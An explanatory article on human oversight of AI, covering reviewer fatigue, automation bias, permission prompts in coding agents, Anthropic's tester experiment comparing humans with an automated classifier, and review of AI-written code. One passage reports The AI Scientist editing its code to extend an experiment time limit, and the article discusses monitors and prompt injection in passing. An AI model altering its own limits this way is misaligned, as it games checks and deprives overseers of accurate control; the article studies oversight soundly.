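# Human reviewers in long-running oversight of AI: interfaces, feedback and working conditions

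## What human reviewers of AI do and how their work is measured

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and step in when something is wrong. A reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects those outputs or proposed actions. Reviewers include radiologists who read scans alongside detection software, programmers who approve a coding agent's commands, moderators who rule on posts that a classifier has flagged, and paid raters who compare chatbot answers. Psychologists studied similar jobs in radar aircraft, process plants and cockpits long before modern AI, and most of the vocabulary for measuring reviewers comes from that research.

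Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as something an organisation has to set up deliberately, with people assigned, trained and empowered to intervene. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Several people often share the work. With software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, for example, a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan together with the software's flags and decides about one patient. A senior radiologist audits such decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the software's accuracy over time. A compliance officer may order retraining. Only the doctor reading the scan can correct a diagnosis before it affects the patient.

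AI agents have made ordinary users reviewers too. An agent takes a goal in plain language, makes a plan and carries it out through software tools. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) object that the companies behind agents treat users as the safety mechanism, often without giving them the time, information or authority to supervise.

### Temporary and permanent roles

An organisation may want reviewers only temporarily, to check every output of a new system until its error rate is low enough or another program takes over the checking. In other settings the work has no planned end, because the law requires human oversight, a company needs someone who can answer for the outcome, or the stakes are too high to rely on a machine alone. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) sort the grounds for oversight into ethical, legal and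 practical ones, and add that the first two apply mostly in high-risk settings.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) expected people to stay involved with automated plants because automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept a high-risk system with no human component. Passi and Singh make a stronger claim about AI agents, that human oversight will always be necessary. They argue that an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or the plan into actions, and that better agents will fail less often but will still fail. Their conclusion follows only if a person catches the remaining failures better than another machine would. Passi and Singh themselves give a reason to doubt this, since they think a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent.

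An organization may keep a human reviewer for liability reasons even if the reviewer can't reliably prevent failures. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent.

If the role is permanent, the employer also has to develop reviewers' expertise. Temporary reviewers usually arrive with skills from doing the work by hand, and may leave before those skills fade. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

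### Before, during and after the act

Reviewers can approve an action before it happens. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI announced in 2025, can navigate websites, use connected services and log into accounts. Before taking a consequential action, it shows the user a permission prompt and waits for an answer. Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many prompts that they stop reading them closely.

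Reviewers can also watch a system live. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of a safety operator overseeing a fleet of warehouse robots. The robots navigate and pick items on their own while the operator watches summary figures and camera feeds on a dashboard. The robots don't wait for the operator's approval, so the operator has to notice problems unprompted. Passi and Singh remark that a pause button is of little use to a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

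In asynchronous review, people check records after the event. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who read anonymised logs of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Students had already read any bad explanations the tutors found. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

Reviewing an AI system's work afterward depends on good records, because the finished result may not show how the system reached it. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a program for automated research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The testers had set a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiments run faster. A reviewer who saw only the final result might have found nothing wrong.

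Baum and Laux base their classification on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The two can look much alike on a screen. A system that acts once a human approves has a gate, while a system that gives the human a short time to veto has a switch. If the reviewer walks away, the first system stops and the second carries on as though the reviewer had agreed.

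Delay alone does not determine which kind of control a reviewer has. If decisions are held overnight until a reviewer checks them, the reviewer can still stop each one, and Baum and Laux class this with live supervision. The tutors, by contrast, could influence only the assistant's later behaviour.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people in the switch position who have the preparation and means to intervene. Someone who must click "approve" every time is a gate, a working part of the process who can approve everything without judging any of it. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, but it distinguishes a person's presence from their effect, which also matters for legal duties. One person may hold both positions. The driver of a self-driving car, for example, may have to set the destination, and so be a gate for that choice, but only supervise the driving.

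Baum and Laux add that a reviewer's initially independent judgement can come to depend on the system over long service. Their example is a clinician who has worked for a long time with software that predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate, and who has adopted the software's way of assessing risk. Such a clinician may still overrule individual alerts, but is less likely to catch errors that they now share with the software. Baum and Laux present this as a conceptual possibility and do not measure it.

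### Hit rate, false alarm rate and decision threshold

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates good outputs from bad. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of errors or threats that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs or harmless items that the reviewer rejects or flags. Both are needed, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

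Both depend on the reviewer's decision threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting an item. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such tasks, assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of being faulty. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some good items look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer rejects items whose impression is stronger than the threshold. The distance between the two groups' averages measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart, and the threshold can move without changing that ability.

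Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer catches 80 errors, misses 20 and wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. If the reviewer then becomes more reluctant to reject outputs, the false alarm rate can fall to 1% without any change in the reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from correct ones.

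The new hit rate follows from the old figures if both groups of impressions form bell curves of equal width. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average correct output. With a hit rate of 80%, the same threshold is 0.84 below the average faulty output, so the averages are about 2.49 apart. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises the threshold to 2.33 above the average correct output. This is only 0.16 below the average faulty output, so about 56% of faulty outputs lie above the threshold.

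| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 80 | 20 | 495 | 94.3% |
| Higher threshold | 56 | 44 | 99 | about 98.5% |
| Perfect reviewer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Rejects 100 outputs at random | about 1 | about 99 | about 99 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Approval rate alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects at random both approve 99%. After the shift, the reviewer's approval rate is closer to the ideal, even though the reviewer misses more than twice as many errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure too, because a person who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

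The higher threshold results in 396 fewer rejections of correct outputs but 24 more missed errors. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Why reviewers miss things

Reviewers can detect less the longer they work without a break. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and it grows with time on task, meaning the time or number of items since the reviewer's last break. Research on it began during the Second World War, when British airborne observers watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, they missed more and more signals as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem in the laboratory. In his clock test, people watched a hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported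 the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes these results and traces a long dispute about what declines. In 1963, one study found that observers raised their threshold for reporting a signal, while another found that they lost some of their ability to tell signals from non-signals. More recently, Thomson and colleagues argued that many apparent losses of ability are actually threshold shifts. When false alarms are already close to zero, they have no room to fall, so a higher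 threshold appears in the data only as fewer hits. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked much of the older literature. A third possibility is that people look away or daydream for a while and respond to nothing during that time.

Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement but only four earlier ones on people doing their real jobs. Of the two that concerned radar, one reported a drop after 30 to 45 minutes and the other, with 16 operators, found none.

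People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made this pattern, called the prevalence effect, widely known with experiments on visual search. In such studies, lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, although real faults are often rarer than that. All of them used images or displays, so we can only infer how the results apply to people who read code or text.

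Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, or of failing to check for problems because the machine reported none. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed the idea in research for NASA on automated cockpits. In *Automation*, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem that the aid failed to detect, from commission errors, where they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information. In one experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft through eight short trials, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

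The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of them. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. The group with the aid still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid helped on ordinary events but led to new errors on the exceptional ones, which are the events a reviewer is there to catch. Designers have since tried cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes reviewers think first, for example by having them record a judgement before they see the AI's answer.

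Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can weaken an operator's skills over time. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, typically watching the system and taking over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves becomes harder to recall. That knowledge also develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness. A formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. But a takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than average.

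Bainbridge argued that the obvious remedies fall short. Operators can be made to keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Operators also get less practice when a system works well, so the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training. Bainbridge reasoned mainly from process plants and aircraft, where an operator must stabilise a physical process within minutes or seconds. Reviewers of documents or scans rarely face that kind of emergency, but the argument about skill loss, a decline in a person's ability to do the task unaided after a period of working with AI, still applies to them. Someone who can no longer do the task will struggle to recognise when the machine has done it badly.

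### What reviewers find out about their own mistakes

Practice improves judgement only if people learn how their judgements turned out, and review work is poorly set up for this. When a reviewer wrongly rejects an output, the mistake usually comes to light because someone revises the output, complains or runs another test. An error in an approved output surfaces later and somewhere else, if at all. In the worked example, the 20 missed errors are among 9,425 approvals, so a colleague who rechecked 500 approvals at random would expect to find about one.

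Estimating how often breast-screening readers catch cancer takes years of follow-up, because the estimate must include cancers that come to light after screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the screening of 1,069,566 women in England. Readers found cancer in 8,761 of them, and a further 2,046 had a cancer that came to light through symptoms within three years. Some employers shorten the wait by planting test items, which are known errors or threats, in the normal stream of work to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, arguing that operators would then stop trusting it.

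Feedback to the reviewer tells reviewers whether their decisions were right or had any effect. Feedback to the system means using those decisions to change the AI, for instance by retraining it on reviewers' corrections. An organisation can have one without the other. For example, it may train a model on thousands of human judgements and never tell the reviewers what effect they had. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues observed remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

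Feedback can improve or worsen a reviewer's performance. Mackworth found that information about performance counteracted the vigilance decrement, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision enlarges the prevalence effect. Their explanation is that when faults are rare, nearly every message confirms that the reviewer was right to let an item pass, so the reviewer learns to expect no faults. In the worked example, such messages would confirm 9,405 approvals and report 20 misses. Feedback that exaggerates misses can instead lower the threshold for flagging an item. Summaries at the end of a block of work might inform reviewers without teaching them to expect no faults. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of such summaries on the threshold, but all six of their estimates came from a single publication.

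## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI agents that read files, edit code and run commands on a programmer's computer. Some of these actions can do harm that leaves no trace in the finished code, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server. Coding agents therefore show the programmer permission prompts before many actions. Some of the most detailed figures on how people answer these prompts come from Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic began giving most of these decisions to a second AI model by default, and used those figures to justify the change.

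### What a prompt shows and what the user can answer

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude, the AI model inside Claude Code, needs permission to run a project's tests. The prompt shows the type of action (a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system), a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command, `npm test`. Four possible answers appear below the command.

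| Answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once. |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The command runs, and Claude Code saves a rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and an automated classifier takes over most later approvals in the session. |
| No | The command does not run, and Claude stops working unless the user gives a reason. |

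The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If the user refuses a command, Claude receives the comment as the reason and continues with the task. If the user approves it, Claude receives the comment only after the command has run, so a user who wants a different command has to refuse this one.

Saved answers build up into a set of rules. An allow-rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask-rule forces a prompt, and a deny-rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny-rules first, then ask-rules, then allow-rules, so a narrow allow-rule cannot override a broad deny-rule. The wording of an allow-rule determines how much control the user gives up. In the version-control program Git, a rule for `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers every Git command, including those that discard work. A rule for every command that begins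 with `python` is wider still, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the rule applies to every later session in the same project. People may choose that option because they are tired of being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

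Users can also turn on bypass mode, which switches off nearly all prompts and safety checks. Anthropic tells them to use it only in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, where the agent cannot cause damage.

### How often people refuse

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But when Claude presents a whole plan before it starts work, users reject it 39% of the time.

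Neither figure measures how carefully people read. Even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when faults are rare, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which is also how they ask for changes, so many rejected plans may have been harmless but not what the user wanted. Still, one would expect this gap if people read plans more closely. A plan arrives before the work begins and describes the whole task, whereas command prompts interrupt the user repeatedly, often in the middle of something else.

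Many users had also removed the prompts that matter most. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had handwritten an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone with a handwritten rule had one that set hardly any limits. The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users had left on.

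In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that warning people about incidents is enough. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

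The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied weighed an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They scrutinised requests more or less closely depending on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. A high approval rate may therefore combine quick approvals of familiar commands with careful attention to a few others. Finding out whether people notice dangerous commands requires showing them one and observing what they do.

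### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no harm.

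The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that decides on actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

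| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would thus have raised the hit rate by about half a percentage point, but that person would have had to answer every prompt.

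Testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have been expected to catch about 16 if people and the classifier made mistakes independently. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a person is a weaker backup than the overall hit rate suggests.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

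The number of prompts may not have caused this fall. Anthropic says only that the dangerous prompt came "partway through" the session, and does not say whether its position was random. If it was not, the testers who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance because they worked fast and approved quickly from the start. Random placement would not fully solve this problem, because only people whose sessions produced that many prompts could be tested so late. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in each group.

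If the fall is real, fatigue could explain it, but so could the prevalence effect, since the earlier prompts were harmless. The experiment also can't distinguish a loss of attention from a higher decision threshold, because Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. In other kinds of work, people do not always get worse over a long session. The breast-screening readers whom Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied, for example, performed at a roughly steady level.

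Several features of the design may have made the testers look worse than working programmers. They had nothing to lose because the projects were not their own, and a person who knows the environment is only a test may reasonably approve almost anything. They had also not chosen the task, which made it harder to tell whether a command fitted it. It is unclear how much they knew about programming, since Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers" while its chart caption calls them developers. Other features may have made them look better. They knew someone was watching, and they all got a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, whereas harmful commands in real work can be less obvious.

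Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, which is enough to estimate the group's average but not to show whether a few people catch such commands reliably while most catch none. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The programmer and writer Simon Willison discusses the post under the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" will not behave safely. He is more doubtful about the post's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and asks for independent confirmation.

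Human reviewers had a much higher hit rate in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent that handled email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

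The two experiments differ in many ways. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. The prompts covered everyday decisions that take no technical knowledge, such as whether to post publicly about a trip. Yan counted helpful steps as overreach as well as harmful ones, and 30 of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while the public post was approved in only seven cases. It seems that people can refuse unwanted actions when they understand them and encounter them often enough, and that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

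### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real work under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its automated safety pipeline had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

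Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves people working on their own projects.

This comparison is vulnerable to selection effects because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind there were or how many the pipeline flagged. Suppose serious harm occurred in 63 of 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

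Users also choose their approval mode. Someone about to change a company's servers may switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous, so serious accidents could be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval helps prevent them. A fair test would assign the mode at random.

The same post partly describes how flagged activity reaches people inside a laboratory. The pipeline selects sessions after the event, and in this analysis a model graded them. Anthropic does not say when employees read such sessions. It keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent misbehaved while its own staff were using Claude Code. Its engineers also collected 52 dangerous actions that employees had refused at the time or that were noticed afterwards, and used them to test the classifier. This is asynchronous review, and the collected cases provide feedback that helps engineers improve the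 automated check.

### Moving routine approvals to a classifier

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, unless the user had already set another mode. In current versions, it is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations that have turned it off.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except allow-rules so broad that they would let any command through. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. A classifier decides on nearly everything else. It compares the action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or sending secrets outside the company, and checks whether the user asked for it. The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations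 so that they cannot sway the decision toward approval.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can approve a retry of the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, permission prompts return. Users can also write ask-rules for actions they always want to decide on themselves.

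In the terms that Baum and Laux use, auto mode turns the user from a gate into something closer to a switch.

Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, instead of using auto mode, when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on). In its earlier test on the 52 real cases, the classifier missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

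Some users already divide the work this way. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checking each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but switches back when Claude reviews a colleague's work on the engineer's behalf. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so we can learn from them that the arrangement is workable for some teams, but not how common it is. The arrangement also depends on users recognising dangerous sessions in advance, and Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies here too.

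Other companies have moved in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of safeguards in OpenAI's web agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The same document cites a response to a US government consultation in which Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

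A reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. If each request tires the reviewer a little and makes them more likely to approve automatically, then beyond some point each additional request reduces the number of dangerous actions they stop. The safest policy is then to refer fewer actions than possible.

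People do not necessarily answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts. Yan tested two ways of reducing prompts. In one group of 44 people, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that overstepped the task, so most of the prompts deserved refusal. Participants still approved the seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18.

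In another group of 35, participants first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that prompted them for a decision. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants without rules. Participants may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about capacity. Some of the last group joined after random assignment had ended.

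### How supervision changes with experience

Users may handle permission prompts differently as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by their number of past sessions, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in over 40%.

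Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people continue to oversee Claude as they gain trust, but switch from approving each step to watching for trouble. It considers this a reasonable form of supervision.

The figures fit that account, but they also fit others. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. Interruptions are also weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and next most often because Claude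 was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If an agent improves that quickly, it may be right to intervene less.

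### Redesigning the work so that people can oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also start from approval fatigue, but argue that people fail at oversight largely because the developers of agents, and the organisations that use them, have designed the job badly. The user has to pursue a goal while judging permissions, accuracy and possible consequences, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them.

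Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's argument about skill loss to AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, long-term use of AI weakens critical thinking and knowledge of the field. If companies train their systems on approvals from tired users, the systems may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

They want developers and employers to take the needs of human overseers as seriously as the agent's capability, and sort the remedies into six groups.

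| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's, choose whether to see its answer at all, answer a question about what an approval assumes, or verify a consequential step explicitly. |
| Decision design | The agent works within set limits and presents related actions as one batch. Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and a second person checks consequential actions. |
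| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times, refusals and requests for more information, plants known errors, and re-examines past decisions. |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI, practise judging outputs sceptically, and learn to notice when their attention is fading. |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and work in shifts. |
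| Role design | Reviewers have the necessary expertise, do not benefit from approving, and have no output targets that punish careful checking. |

Several of these measures overlap with what Anthropic has done. Auto mode limits what the agent may do alone and checks its actions automatically, and a plan lets the user judge many steps at once. But Anthropic mostly removes the repeated decisions, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people able to make them well.

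Breaks might restore people to how they were at the start of a session, but in the tester experiment, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at that stage. If people approve commands because they have learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, planted errors might change that, but rest will not. Batches and better descriptions would help if people struggle to understand a command out of context. Measures such as shifts and separate reviewers need an organisation to run them, so they would do little for a programmer working alone.

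Mitchell and colleagues recognise that their remedies have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Tracking how long people take over reviews is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also wait before clicking without reading any more.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss three objections to the need for such an effort. One is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as users adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate search results but have to authorise an agent's actions while following a plan that is still under way. They also cite users' own reports of declining attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. They argue that agents are changing too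 fast for users to adapt in time. Writing essays with AI is quite different from approving commands, however. Anthropic's usage figures show that experienced users do adapt, but not whether they become better at preventing harm.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the more practical objection that people just need better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, and several of their own proposals are tools. But they argue that an explanation helps only someone with the energy and knowledge to examine it, and that it can be wrong or steer the user towards the agent's conclusion. They think no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

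The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while regulations and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will make systems act as intended, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when such answers make them less critical.

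This reply mostly does not apply to Anthropic's approach, because a separate classifier that checks the agent does not depend on the agent becoming trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but this leaves open how well people can handle the commands the checks let through. In Anthropic's experiment, testers with ordinary prompts stopped six of 116 such commands. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on whether redesigned prompts and working conditions would do better, but they do not test their proposals.

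## Reviewing code written by AI

The code an agent produces usually still goes to another programmer for review, regardless of who approves the agent's individual commands. Software teams reviewed each other's code long before AI, so code review has established tools and leaves detailed records. Agents have increased the amount of code to read, and the person listed as its author may not have read it.

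### How a change reaches users

A programmer or an agent works on a separate branch of the code and then opens a pull request, a request for the team to merge the changes into the main version. The reviewer sees a description and a list of the added and deleted lines in each file. Automated tests check whether the new code behaves as expected. Reviewers then attach comments to particular lines, the author replies or revises, and the reviewers accept the request, reject it or wait for another revision (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). The team later packages merged code into a release, a numbered version for users. If a merged change causes problems, someone can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

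| Signal | When it arrives | What it tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Usually before approval | The code has a fault that someone thought to test for. |
| Another reviewer's comment | Usually before merging | The first reviewer may have overlooked something. |
| Bug fix | Any time after merging | Something was wrong, but perhaps in older code. |
| Revert | Any time after merging | The team regretted a particular change. |
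| Outage or complaint | After release | Users met a fault, which someone must still trace to a change. |

Only the last three can reveal a fault that every reviewer missed, and none of them has a deadline. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix.

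### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a 1.5-fold increase to AI, based on comparing developers before and after they adopted it, and with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, so the comparisons could not show how much of it AI caused.

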